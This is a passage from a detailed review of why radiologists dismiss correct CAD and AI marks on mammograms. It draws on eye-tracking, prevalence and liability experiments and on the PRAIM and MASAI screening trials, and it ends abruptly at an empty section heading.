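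Hupse and colleagues observed that most radiologists clicked on only a few regions, so they saw fewer false marks, which may have contributed to the gain. The marks on request also came with scores, whereas the ordinary marks were only outlines. The scores may have produced some or all of the gain by helping readers judge spots they had already noticed. Testing ordinary marks with scores, or hidden marks without them, would show how much each change contributed.

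Showing marks on request does not necessarily slow readers down. In an earlier test of an interactive system, readers took an average of 85.9 seconds per case with CAD and 84.7 seconds without it. With CAD, their sensitivity at a low rate of false alarms rose from 25% to 35%.

Psychologists have run similar experiments with students, who can view enough images for targets to be fairly rare. AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* describes two by Trafton Drew and colleagues at the University of Utah. The students searched for a letter T among L shapes and imperfect Ts, and a target appeared in either 50% or 10% of the images. When marks were visible from the start, the 30 students in the first experiment often missed targets that the software had not marked, especially when targets were rare. In the second, 31 other students saw the software's finding only after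 they had selected a spot. The software then no longer increased misses of unmarked targets, and it helped slightly when targets were rare.

Drew's team compared each system only with having no CAD. Psychologists at the University of Warwick compared the two systems directly. They pasted cancers into normal mammograms and trained students with no medical background to find them. One image in ten contained a cancer. The software marked 60% of the cancers correctly, put its mark in the wrong place for another 20% and made no mark for the rest. It also marked a quarter of the healthy images.

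In the first Warwick experiment, the students missed 26% of the cancers when marks appeared automatically and 32% when they could choose to see them after giving a first answer. The false alarm rate was 30% with automatic marks and 17% with optional ones. The students missed more cancers when the marks were optional because they asked to see them on only 34% of the images. A correct mark that a reader never asks to see helps no more than one the reader dismisses, but it would not count as a dismissal.

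In a second experiment, 20 students always saw the marks after their first answer and could then change it. They missed fewer cancers overall than when marks were visible from the start, because they did much better on cancers where the mark was in the wrong place. But they missed more of the correctly marked cancers. Only the timing of the marks differed between the conditions, not the software or its error rate. This suggests that committing to an answer can make people less willing to accept a correct mark.

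The Warwick team also tried to change students' beliefs about CAD by strongly warning them that it could cause them to miss cancers. The warning led to fewer false alarms, and the students still benefited from correct marks. If distrust alone caused people to dismiss correct marks, that benefit should have shrunk. However, the students were looking for a few cancers that they had learned to recognize, and a quick look at the right spot was enough to confirm a correct mark. A radiologist may remain unsure about a subtle lesion after a second look, which leaves more room for general distrust of the software to influence the decision.

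### Experiments with current AI

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Nottingham experiment on AI errors with ten readers from the British screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, judged them again with marks from Lunit's software. Cameras tracked their eyes. The software displayed every region with a score of at least 10 out of 100, a low threshold that lets many weak marks through. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and made false marks on the mammograms of 14 of the 20 healthy women.

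Median reading time again rose with the number of marks, from 25 seconds for mammograms without marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. As in the Texas study, the researchers compared different mammograms, so some of the difference may come from the images rather than the marks.

Surprisingly, on the mammograms of healthy women that had false marks, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. On one such mammogram, the software made three false marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked a spot for recall without AI, and only two did so with it. The low scores may have reassured them, since a score of 10 or 35 out of 100 means that the software detected the spot but rated it as not very suspicious. Practice or memory may also have contributed,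 because the session with AI always came second and the readers had already seen every mammogram.

The eye-tracking results suggest that readers moved past false marks quickly. On mammograms with false marks, their average fixation, the time the eye rests on one point, fell from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes Taib, who called this "a quicker, more superficial review", and reports that correct marks did not change fixation time. The difference of 0.02 seconds is weak evidence that readers hurried past only the false marks, though that would be encouraging if true.

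The readers relied too heavily on the absence of marks. Their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% on the 14 cancers that the software missed. The same readers were sceptical of false marks, a combination that the distinction between compliance and reliance allows. Taib's team concluded that developers should set thresholds to avoid missed cancers, since readers may dismiss the false marks, but without increasing the number of marks.

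That advice assumes that readers can dismiss extra false marks without also dismissing more correct ones. The experiment could not test this because every reader with AI used the same threshold. A marked case was also more likely than not to be cancer, since the software had detected the cancer in 26 cases and made false marks on 14 healthy women. In a screening clinic, a far smaller share of marked cases are cancer, and readers have years to get used to that.

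Pesapane and colleagues changed the accuracy of the AI. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with an AI that recommended a BI-RADS category for each. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of these recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw an altered recommendation before making their own assessment, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36%). With a heatmap showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI, they followed it in 32 of 180 (18%).

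A heatmap might help radiologists recognize bad advice, or it might make them less inclined to take any advice, in which case they would also reject more of the correct recommendations. Their response to the unaltered 70% is therefore as important as their response to the altered 30%. The experiment had only one error rate, so it cannot show whether the radiologists would have trusted the AI more if the researchers had altered 10% of its recommendations.

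Clinics can already vary the false-alarm rate. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, a 2026 study of old screening examinations, set a separate AI threshold for each of three types of mammography machine. This reduced flagged examinations by nearly a third, although the AI would still have sent at least twice as many cases to the consensus conference as the programme normally discusses. In a direct test using those examinations, radiologists could work for some months at each setting. Researchers could then compare how often the radiologists dismissed correct marks on cancers that the AI had marked at both settings.

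## What happens when a reader looks again at a marked cancer

Whether a correct mark leads to a recall depends on how the reader responds to it, as well as on the number, size and timing of the marks. The reader looks at the marked spot and may see a lesion or only ordinary tissue. If they see a lesion, they judge whether it looks suspicious enough to recall the woman. They then keep or change their first verdict. A brighter mark might help a reader who sees only ordinary tissue, but it won't help one who sees the lesion clearly and thinks it is a cyst.

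### Search, recognition and decision

In 1978, Harold Kundel and colleagues published a way to sort missed lesions by tracking the reader's eyes. Wolfe, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *What do experts look at and what do experts find*, applied it to mammograms:

- **Search error:** the reader's eyes never land on or near the lesion.
- **Recognition error:** the eyes land on it but stay for less than about half a second in total (the cut-off is 480 milliseconds).
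- **Decision error:** the eyes stay longer, but the reader still doesn't report the lesion.

A long look suggests that the reader noticed something and decided it was harmless.

Wolfe and colleagues tested 17 people at a radiology congress, most of them radiologists or residents. Each looked at 80 mammograms, 60 of which showed a cancerous mass, and either clicked on a mass or moved on to the next image. They clicked on only about 60% of the masses, leaving many misses to classify. The table compares the results with those of two earlier experiments the team cites, Kundel's on lung nodules in chest X-rays and Elizabeth Krupinski's on mammograms.

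| Misses | Search | Recognition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kundel, chest X-rays | 30% | 25% | 45% |
| Krupinski, experts | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Krupinski, novices | 29% | 42% | 29% |
| Wolfe, all misses | 34% | 27% | 39% |
| Wolfe, misses without a wrong click | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The last row better reflects ordinary reading. In Wolfe's experiment, clicking on a harmless spot brought up the next image, sometimes before the reader had looked at the cancer, which added to the search errors. The exact match with Krupinski's experts is partly luck, since her three experts missed only eight cancers in total.

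The boundary between recognition and decision errors is also rough. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* gives Kundel and Nodine's cut-off as 600 milliseconds, not 480. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* notes that any single cut-off may misclassify errors, because some abnormalities take longer to recognize than others.

A reader can look at a spot without paying attention to it. Trafton Drew and colleagues inserted a picture of a gorilla into lung scans, and 20 of 24 radiologists searching the scans for nodules failed to report it. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) reports that the radiologists' eyes rested on the gorilla for about a third of a second on average, so most of these misses were probably recognition errors. Wolfe's readers behaved similarly with real masses. Even when their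 eyes were within two degrees of a mass, the chance that they would look at it in any of their next three eye movements was only about one in three.

The mix of errors depends on the type of image. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that in breast tomosynthesis, most missed masses were recognition errors, while missed calcifications were split evenly between search and recognition errors. Tomosynthesis removes much of the overlapping tissue, which may make a lesion easier to judge once the reader has noticed it.

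### What a mark can repair

Eugenio Alberdi, who led the reanalysis of the British CAD experiment, said at a conference covered by AuntMinnieEurope that CAD is meant to get the reader to look at a feature, not to tell them that it may be cancer.

After a search error, the reader needs to be shown where to look, and a mark does that. After a recognition error, a mark may help by prompting a longer look. After a decision error, the reader has already looked at the lesion and judged it harmless. Unless the mark comes with a score, it adds only that the software found the spot suspicious, and the reader knows that most such spots are harmless.

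If marks corrected every search error and no other kind, then by Wolfe's figures readers would act on 25% to 34% of the correct marks on cancers they had missed and dismiss the other 66% to 75%. The dismissal rates from Chicago and Florence, 71% and 69% to 75%, fall within that range. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the cancers that CAD marks are not a random sample of those that readers miss, and readers will still reject some lesions when they see them for the first time. Even so, a high dismissal rate needn't mean that readers ignore the marks, since they could look at every one and still dismiss about 70%.

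A second look can correct some decision errors. In 1990, Kundel, Nodine and Krupinski used eye tracking to find places on chest X-rays where radiologists had looked for a long time without reporting anything, then showed them those places again. The review *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* reports that performance improved by 16%, and that readers had looked at missed nodules for 3.1 seconds on average, which is long enough for doubt. The radiologists were looking again at places they had hesitated over, whereas most CAD marks are on tissue that never worried the reader. Wu and Wolfe add that eye-movement feedback has not helped in some other tasks.

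Alberdi and colleagues found only a small gain, about 2 percentage points, on correctly marked areas. This suggests that readers seldom changed a considered decision because of a CAD mark.

### Rare cancers and a stricter criterion

Readers who see few cancers may demand stronger evidence before they act. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this by adding 100 test mammograms to the normal work of a Boston hospital over nine months. Fifty showed cancers, and the other 50 came from women who had stayed free of cancer for at least two years. The test cases had invented names and records, and they raised the share of cancers in the department's work only from about 0.3% to 1%. None of the 14 radiologists reported recognizing a test case.

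Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

| | In routine work | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mammograms with cancer | about 1% | 50% |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women recalled | 20% | 27% |

The difference in missed cancers was statistically significant, but the difference in false recalls was not. One of the cancers missed in routine work was a 10-millimetre cluster of calcifications in a 56-year-old woman, which all six radiologists found in the laboratory. They all found six of the other 14 cancers missed in routine work too, and at least one of them found each of the remaining eight.

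The rarity of cancer could have caused these misses in two ways. Research on visual search shows that people looking for something rare give up sooner and are less willing to call an ambiguous object a target. A mark can counteract giving up early by sending the reader back to the right place, but the reader still applies the same strict criterion there.

A stricter criterion alone doesn't quite account for the averages. In the bell-curve model used earlier, a reader with the laboratory group's discrimination whose stricter criterion cut false recalls from 27% to 20% would miss about 17% of cancers, rather than the observed 30%. The rest of the difference could come from a less thorough search or from chance. There were only 50 healthy women, so the true false-recall rate in routine work could have been as low as 11%. At that rate, a reader with a stricter criterion alone would miss about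 28% of cancers. Laboratory work by David Gur and colleagues, which Evans and colleagues cite, supports the criterion explanation, because changing the share of abnormal cases shifted readers' confidence but not their overall discrimination.

The comparison has an unavoidable weakness, because the two sessions differed in more than the number of cancers. A recall in the laboratory sent nobody for a biopsy. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should be more motivated when they believe the patients are real, which would reduce misses in the clinic. But readers also have more reason to avoid false recalls when patients are real, and that would shift their criterion in the same direction as the rarity of cancer.

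CAD marks were available on the test images, but Evans and colleagues did not separate marked cancers from unmarked ones, so their result measures missed cancers rather than dismissed marks. The result still makes it more likely that laboratory experiments underestimate how often readers dismiss correct marks in the clinic.

### Subtle lesions

Some cancers are hard for almost everyone. In Wolfe's experiment, the images that readers took longer to judge were also the ones they judged less accurately (the correlation between response time and accuracy across images was −0.82). Across readers, the correlation was only 0.08, and the six breast specialists did no better than the seven residents. Wolfe and colleagues also cite a study in which experienced readers' eyes took longer to reach cancers that clinical readers had missed than those they had found. In CADET II, three-quarters of the dismissed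 marks were on subtle lesions.

Subtlety can't be the whole explanation, because seven of the 15 cancers missed in Boston were later found by all six radiologists. In Ikeda's study, 48 of the 72 marked findings would have led at least one of five radiologists to recall a woman.

The effect of a cancer's subtlety probably depends on the reader's criterion for recall. A reader recalls an obvious cancer whether the criterion is strict or lenient. A subtle cancer meets a lenient criterion but not a strict one, so the same reader may recall it on a day with many cancers and dismiss it on a day with none.

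### Spots that have not changed

A marked spot that looks the same as it did two or three years ago seems less likely to be cancer, since cancers usually grow. Readers rely heavily on comparisons with earlier mammograms. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which radiologists compared mammograms showing cancer with earlier, negative ones from the same women. Switching between the two images in the same place on the screen made the radiologists about 15% faster and 6% more accurate than viewing them side by side.

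To illustrate how much the comparison might help with invented numbers, suppose that 70% of marked cancers and 10% of harmless marked spots have visibly changed since the last screen. The odds of cancer would then fall to a third for an unchanged spot and rise sevenfold for a changed one. For software that makes 0.12 false marks per examination, the odds after a normal reading were about 1 to 270. They would fall to about 1 to 810 for an unchanged spot and rise to about 1 to 39 for a changed one, which is close to the Dutch recall threshold.

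On these numbers, dismissing every unchanged spot is sensible but still misses 30% of the marked cancers. Slow-growing cancers make this a real risk. In the Norwegian study described earlier, Lunit's software had correctly marked many of the selected cancers four years before diagnosis. A reader could have seen the same faint spot at two successive screenings and been reassured because it looked familiar.

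It is harder to say how many dismissals the earlier mammogram causes. Testing this directly would mean showing readers the same marked cancers with and without the earlier mammogram.

### Too little weight on AI advice

A reader may also give the software's opinion less weight than its accuracy deserves. The most detailed evidence comes from chest X-rays. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists judge cases drawn from 324 Stanford patients, with and without AI predictions and with and without the patient's clinical history. The radiologists estimated the probability of each condition and said whether they would follow it up. The study treated the average opinion of five chest specialists as the correct answer.

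The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their average accuracy, whereas access to the clinical history did.

To find out why, the economists fitted a model to cases that the same radiologist had judged both with and without AI:

log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction + *d* × log odds from the radiologist's own reading

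For someone who followed Bayes' rule, *b* and *d* would both equal 1, with the likelihood ratio adjusted for information available to both the AI and the radiologist. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88.

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 10%, and the AI's prediction is 20 times as likely if the condition is present as if it is absent. If the two opinions were independent, the radiologist should raise the estimate to 69%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist raises it to only 24%, treating the AI's prediction as if it were only about twice as likely when the condition is present.

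The second mistake concerns overlapping information. The AI and the radiologist look at the same X-ray, so an AI prediction often repeats something the radiologist has already taken into account. The best-fitting model suggests that radiologists ignored this overlap and treated the AI as an independent opinion. Overlap partly justifies giving the AI a small weight, but radiologists still underweighted it in a version of the model that allowed for the overlap, where *b* was only 0.53 and *d* was about 1.

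These mistakes did the most harm when the AI's predictions were uncertain. AI improved radiologists' accuracy when it gave a high probability that a condition was absent, and reduced their accuracy when its estimates were in the middle of the range. It also made radiologists less accurate on cases where, without it, they had been confident that the condition was absent. These cases resemble a mammogram that a radiologist reads as normal before seeing a mark. Most of those confident readings were right, so moving toward the AI's estimate reduced accuracy on average, although radiologists who were reluctant to move would miss some real disease.

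Distrust doesn't seem to explain the low weight the radiologists gave the AI. They had seen a summary of its accuracy and 50 worked examples, and only 16% of those surveyed afterwards thought it inaccurate. Paying some of them for accuracy made no significant difference. In a later analysis of the same data, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit from AI. Martin (2026) found larger gains from AI among radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy. If that holds for mammography, feedback on readers' own misses might help more than further reassurance about the software.

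In the experiment by Branch and colleagues, radiologists who saw no mammogram, and so had no opinion of their own to defend, greatly overestimated the chance of cancer after a positive CAD result. That seems to contradict the result here, but people may believe a machine too readily when they have nothing else to go on and still give it too little weight after looking for themselves.

The chest experiment is an imperfect guide to breast screening. The medical conditions in it were far more common than breast cancer is in screening, and the AI gave a probability for the whole image instead of marking a spot. Readers who give little weight to the AI's advice would dismiss it even more often in screening, because the odds of cancer start much lower there and must rise further to justify a recall.

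### Attachment to the first opinion

Early CAD users had to finish an unaided reading before they saw any marks, so accepting a mark meant admitting that they had just missed something. Destounis thought that experts had usually made up their minds by the time they saw the marks. The Warwick students missed more correctly marked cancers when they had to answer before seeing the marks.

The evidence that radiologists become attached to their first opinion is weaker. In one part of the chest X-ray experiment, 35 radiologists judged 50 patients without AI and then judged the same patients with it. In another, at least two weeks separated readings of the same patient, so radiologists had a less fresh opinion to defend. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the order of the readings affected diagnostic quality. In the 1990 eye-tracking experiment, radiologists improved when they reconsidered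 spots they had passed over, which also counts against a strong attachment.

A reader who rejects a lesion twice may be defending the first answer, or may see the same features and reach the same conclusion. Showing the same marked lesions to a second reader of similar skill, who has not committed to an answer, could help distinguish these explanations. If the second reader accepts more of the marks, attachment to the first answer is a likely cause of the repeated rejections.

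### Recall limits and lawsuits

Screening programmes monitor how many women each reader recalls, and a reader with an unusually high rate may have to explain it. This gives readers a reason to dismiss marks. A British reader who judges 5,000 mammograms a year might recall 4% of the women, or 200. Software with 0.12 false marks per examination would show this reader about 600 false marks a year. Acting on one in ten would add 60 recalls and raise the rate to 5.2%, which would be obvious in the next audit. At the American rates used earlier, the software would also mark about two cancers that the reader had missed. If the reader dismissed those marks, they might not learn about the cancers until years later, if ever.

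Additional recalls bring little benefit. Diagnostic Imaging's *CAD comes under scrutiny in breast screening debate* cites an estimate that each 1% increase in the recall rate raises the rate of cancers detected by 0.022%. If both figures are percentage points, that is one extra cancer for every 45 extra recalls, slightly worse than the one for every 36 in the Dutch study. A limit on recalls can therefore be good policy and still discourage readers from acting on the rare correct mark. This argument rests on arithmetic, and testing it would require comparing how the same readers treat marks under different limits.

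The threat of a lawsuit, by contrast, discourages readers from dismissing marks. *Radiologist burnout* reports that fear of a lawsuit was the third most common source of stress in a survey of breast imaging specialists, affecting more than 52% of them. It also notes that some institutions keep a permanent record of the AI's findings with the images. If a reader dismissed a correct mark, that record would show a jury where the software had placed it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who had already observed that once someone points out a lesion to jurors, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a professional for missing it.

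Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how much an AI's opinion matters to potential jurors. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One version did not mention AI, and the other four varied whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether participants learned its error rates.

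In the brain case, participants sided with the patient's lawyers this often:

| What participants read about the AI | Sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No AI | just over 56% |
| AI also found nothing | 50% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |
| AI also found nothing, with its error rate | about 33% |

The error rate in the last row was the false omission rate, the share of the AI's negative results that are wrong. Knowing this rate made participants more forgiving of the radiologist's mistake, presumably because it showed that the AI often made the same one. For a dismissed mark, the relevant figure is the share of positive results that are wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that error rates also made participants judge the radiologist less harshly when the AI had disagreed with the radiologist. After a normal reading,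 a lawyer in a mammography case could truthfully say that more than 99% of marks are false, even with software that makes only 0.12 false marks per examination.

A follow-up by the same group, published in March 2026, varied whether the radiologist read the scan before the AI flagged it. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty if they looked at the scan only once, after the AI's flag, compared with 53% if they had also read it beforehand. Baird said radiologists have an incentive to agree with AI because, if they disagree and are wrong, it will be used against them.

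According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, Bernstein and colleagues suggest that reading the images both before and after seeing the AI's result should also stop radiologists from anchoring on its answer. That is plausible, but the Warwick results suggest that this routine, which best protects radiologists in court, may also make them more likely to stick with a wrong first verdict and dismiss a correct mark.

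Both experiments measured what members of the public thought of a short written case. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case together, and most malpractice claims settle before a trial. The experiments also didn't measure how radiologists respond to the threat of a lawsuit. Agarwal and colleagues considered whether liability might make radiologists raise their estimates after AI advice but never lower them. Their data didn't fit that pattern, but their study used old X-rays that nobody could have sued over.

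Fear of a lawsuit seems to have limited influence on whether radiologists dismiss marks. Radiologists in Freer and Ulissey's American practice still dismissed more than 97% of them. An extra recall affects a radiologist's recall rate within weeks, while a lawsuit over any one dismissed mark is very unlikely.

### Accepting what the software gets wrong

Readers who resist correct marks can also trust the software too much. In the 2026 experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers' sensitivity fell sharply on cancers that the AI did not mark. Their eyes also settled on fewer places per second in these mammograms, 0.44 with AI and 0.47 without it.

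The three kinds of error help explain how the same reader can rely too much on marks and also dismiss correct ones. Over-reliance seems to begin during the search, when the reader examines unmarked tissue less carefully. Dismissal usually comes later, when the reader has looked at the marked spot and trusts their own judgement of it. However, the small difference in eye movements probably can't account for such a large drop in sensitivity. Some readers may have noticed the unmarked cancers but taken the lack of a mark as a sign that they were harmless, which would be a decision error.

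Hall quotes from Paola Clauser's editorial on the study. Clauser, of the Medical University of Vienna, warns that radiologists used to a good system may not notice when a software update makes it worse. She recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of local cases. Hall advises readers to search an unmarked mammogram as thoroughly as they would without AI. They can do this without becoming more sceptical of the marks that do appear.

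## AI alerts shown to a reader who has judged the mammogram normal

The German safety net shows an alert and marks the suspicious region only after a radiologist has called a highly suspicious mammogram normal. The software records whether the radiologist then accepts or rejects the alert.

The largest test of this design is PRAIM, a German study by Eisemann and colleagues that ran at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. For each examination, the 119 radiologists could use either their usual viewing software or an AI-supported viewer from the German company Vara. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers used Vara's viewer. The AI group included 260,739 women and the control group 201,079. According to Vara's *Autonomous AI for European Breast Screening*, a page for prospective customers, the software now covers more than half of Germany's national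 screening.

### What the reader sees

Vara uses one model to find examinations that are very unlikely to show cancer, which the viewer tags "normal" in the worklist. It uses a separate model to find the most suspicious examinations, which can trigger an alert. The thresholds were meant to tag about 60% of examinations as normal and select about 1.5% for alerts, leaving the rest with neither. If a radiologist accepts an alert, the examination goes to the consensus conference.

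The first reading was not completely unaided, because radiologists could see the "normal" tags before they opened an examination. If the tag was missing, they knew the examination was among the 41% the software had not cleared, but not whether it was also in the top 1.5%.

Some radiologists read the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual one for the rest, including those that could have set off an alert. They switched because Vara's viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four views at once, and because annotations made in one viewer did not display well in another at the consensus conference. In the control group, 3,140 examinations scored high enough for an alert, but neither reader was using the software that would have shown it, so the alerts could not help these women even though nobody had dismissed them.

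### From 3,959 examinations to 204 cancers

The table follows the most suspicious examinations in the AI group.

| Step | Examinations | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Score high enough for an alert | 3,959 | |
| Reader judged it normal and saw the alert | 2,233 | 56% |
| Reader accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
| Woman recalled | 541 | 50% |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 | 38% |

In the 1,726 examinations where no alert appeared, the reader had presumably already found something suspicious. Readers rejected 1,156 (52%) of the 2,233 alerts they saw. Of the alerts they accepted, 536 did not lead to a recall after the consensus conference. Overall, 24% of the alerts shown led to a recall and 9% to a cancer diagnosis.

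Individual radiologists may have rejected more than 52%, because the study counts examinations rather than each reader's decisions. Both readers used Vara's viewer for 107,769 of the women. If both saw an alert and only one accepted it, the examination would presumably count as accepted.

The readers seem to have considered the alerts. They spent a median of 99 seconds on safety-net examinations, compared with 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. In the Texas study of older CAD, each mark added only about five seconds. Some of the extra time in the safety-net study was probably due to harder images, and that study doesn't report separate times for accepted and rejected alerts.

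Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This is probably too strong, because every woman had a second reader who might have found the cancer anyway. Still, the alerts clearly helped. After adjustment for the switching between viewers, the detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was slightly lower with AI. The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, so the alerts could account for most of the gain. However, the raw detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the adjustment.

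One cancer for every 11 alerts is a far better yield than the odds of about 1 to 100 calculated earlier for a strict flag after a normal reading. Vara's threshold is stricter still, and its accepted alerts can also reveal cancers that would have stayed hidden for more than a year, which the earlier calculations did not include.

Radiologists were more willing to act on their own suspicions than these results seem to justify. In the AI group, 8,032 examinations went to the consensus conference although the software had tagged them normal. The panels recalled 1,905 of these women, of whom 20 (about 1%) had cancer, compared with 38% of the women recalled after an accepted alert. Readers presumably rejected the alerts that looked least suspicious, so these figures don't show that the rejected alerts warranted a recall too.

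### Cancers behind the rejected alerts

Eisemann and colleagues do not report how many women with a rejected alert later turned out to have cancer. Their minimum follow-up was only 200 days. They say the rejections may have been correct decisions that kept recalls down, or missed chances to find more cancers early, and they planned to find out which after two to three years. The last women screened reached the three-year point in February 2026, but the team does not appear to have published the answer by early December.

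*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* tested a safety-net score on old mammograms, which gives some idea of what readers shown such alerts might find. The most suspicious 1% comes to about 10,200 examinations. Screening had found a cancer in 3,795 of these. It found none in the other 6,400 or so, but 147 of them (about 2.3%) were followed by an interval cancer. For the most suspicious 2%, the corresponding figure was 1.7%.

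A guess of 2% for PRAIM would therefore be reasonable if only interval cancers counted. Including next-round cancers would raise it, perhaps by a lot, because in the British data Google's system flagged more than twice as many of those as of interval cancers. But the readers and panels had already picked out the most worrying cases.

The next table shows what different shares would mean for the 1,692 examinations in which the reader rejected the alert or the panel did not recall the woman. It assumes that no woman with a rejected alert was recalled because of the other reader, but the study does not report whether any were.

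| Share with cancer | Cancers not found | Share of all cancers behind the alerts shown | False recalls per extra cancer if all had been recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17 | 8% | 99 |
| 2% | 34 | 14% | 49 |
| 5% | 85 | 29% | 19 |
| 10% | 169 | 45% | 9 |

The Dutch radiologists described earlier accepted roughly 19 to 36 extra recalls for each extra cancer detected. By that standard, recalling all 1,692 women would have been worthwhile only if more than about 3% to 5% of them had cancer. If fewer did, dismissing the whole group was the better policy, although some of the alerts probably did deserve a recall. Recalling all the women would also have raised the recall rate from 44.5 to 51.0 per 1,000.

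The table also makes it very unlikely that German readers rejected correct marks as often as readers in Chicago, who rejected 71% of the correct marks on cancers they had missed. Readers can reject half of all alerts and still accept most of the correct ones. For PRAIM to match the Chicago rate, about 500 (30%) of the 1,692 women would need to have had cancer. That would be 1.9 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, more than the 1.8 interval cancers per 1,000 examinations, flagged or not, in the study of a million mammograms.

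Some cancers in the rejected group will also be outside the marked spot. In the tomosynthesis study by Moshina and colleagues, the software marked the wrong place in 11 of the 27 interval cancers for which it made any mark.

### Scores before the reading and marks after it

The Swedish MASAI trial is the strongest test of whether AI improves screening, because it randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, compared 53,043 women screened with the AI system Transpara and 52,872 screened by ordinary double reading. In the Transpara group, one reader examined mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two readers examined those that scored 10.

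The radiologists saw the score before they began. The marks stayed hidden until the radiologist turned them on at the end of the reading, before giving a verdict. The trial team wanted the scores to influence the reading, and so deliberately used the prevalence effect from the Boston experiment. The effect should lead radiologists to miss fewer cancers among high-scoring examinations and make fewer false recalls among low-scoring ones.

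The software labelled 655 examinations as extra high risk, and the instructions were to recall these women unless the finding was obviously false. The radiologists recalled 38.9% of them, or about 255. The 61% they did not recall, about 400 women, can't be compared directly with the 52% in PRAIM, because the 655 include cancers that the radiologists would have noticed without help. Hernström and colleagues regard the low recall rate as a sign of how important it is for radiologists to discard false flags. Recalling all 655 would have raised total recalls in the AI group by more than a third.

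Although radiologists dismissed many flags, screening with AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in ordinary screening, with only slightly more false recalls (772 versus 765). The gain in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% over the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists came to trust the software as they learned the results of further tests, which would mean that they dismissed fewer correct marks over time. But only recalled women have these tests, so radiologists can learn from them that they were right to accept a mark, but not that they were wrong to dismiss one.

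The final results came in January 2026. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*). Over two years, 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other group had an interval cancer (ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*). The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher.

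Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. If a radiologist dismissed a correct mark on such a cancer, it would not be included in the interval cancer count, so a low interval cancer rate is weak evidence that dismissals do little harm.

Neither the 2025 paper nor the abstract of the final results counts the cancers that the software marked in women whom the radiologists did not recall. In *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto quotes the trial's leader, Kristina Lång, as saying that her team was reviewing the interval cancers to see which were missed and which were visible in retrospect. The team is also running the software on the control group's mammograms, which should show how radiologists without AI handled examinations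 with the same scores.

A rough guess from older data is that readers dismissed a correct mark in about one in four of the interval cancers in MASAI's AI group. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 45.0% of interval cancers on old mammograms. In the study by Koch and colleagues, 78% of the interval cancers with a top score also had a correct mark on at least one view. Applied to the 93 interval cancers in MASAI's control group, these figures give about 32 with a correct mark. If marks prevented 11 of those in the AI group, readers would have dismissed a correct mark in about 21 of its 82 interval cancers.

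The true number could easily be half or twice that. The difference of 11 may be due to chance, and only 7.2% of examinations in the trial got a top score, compared with the intended 10%. Marks on examinations with scores of 8 and 9 would add to the total. Based on Koch's evidence, only about a quarter of the dismissed marks would lie on a sign that reviewers would put in one of the two most visible categories.

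### Two verdicts from the same reader

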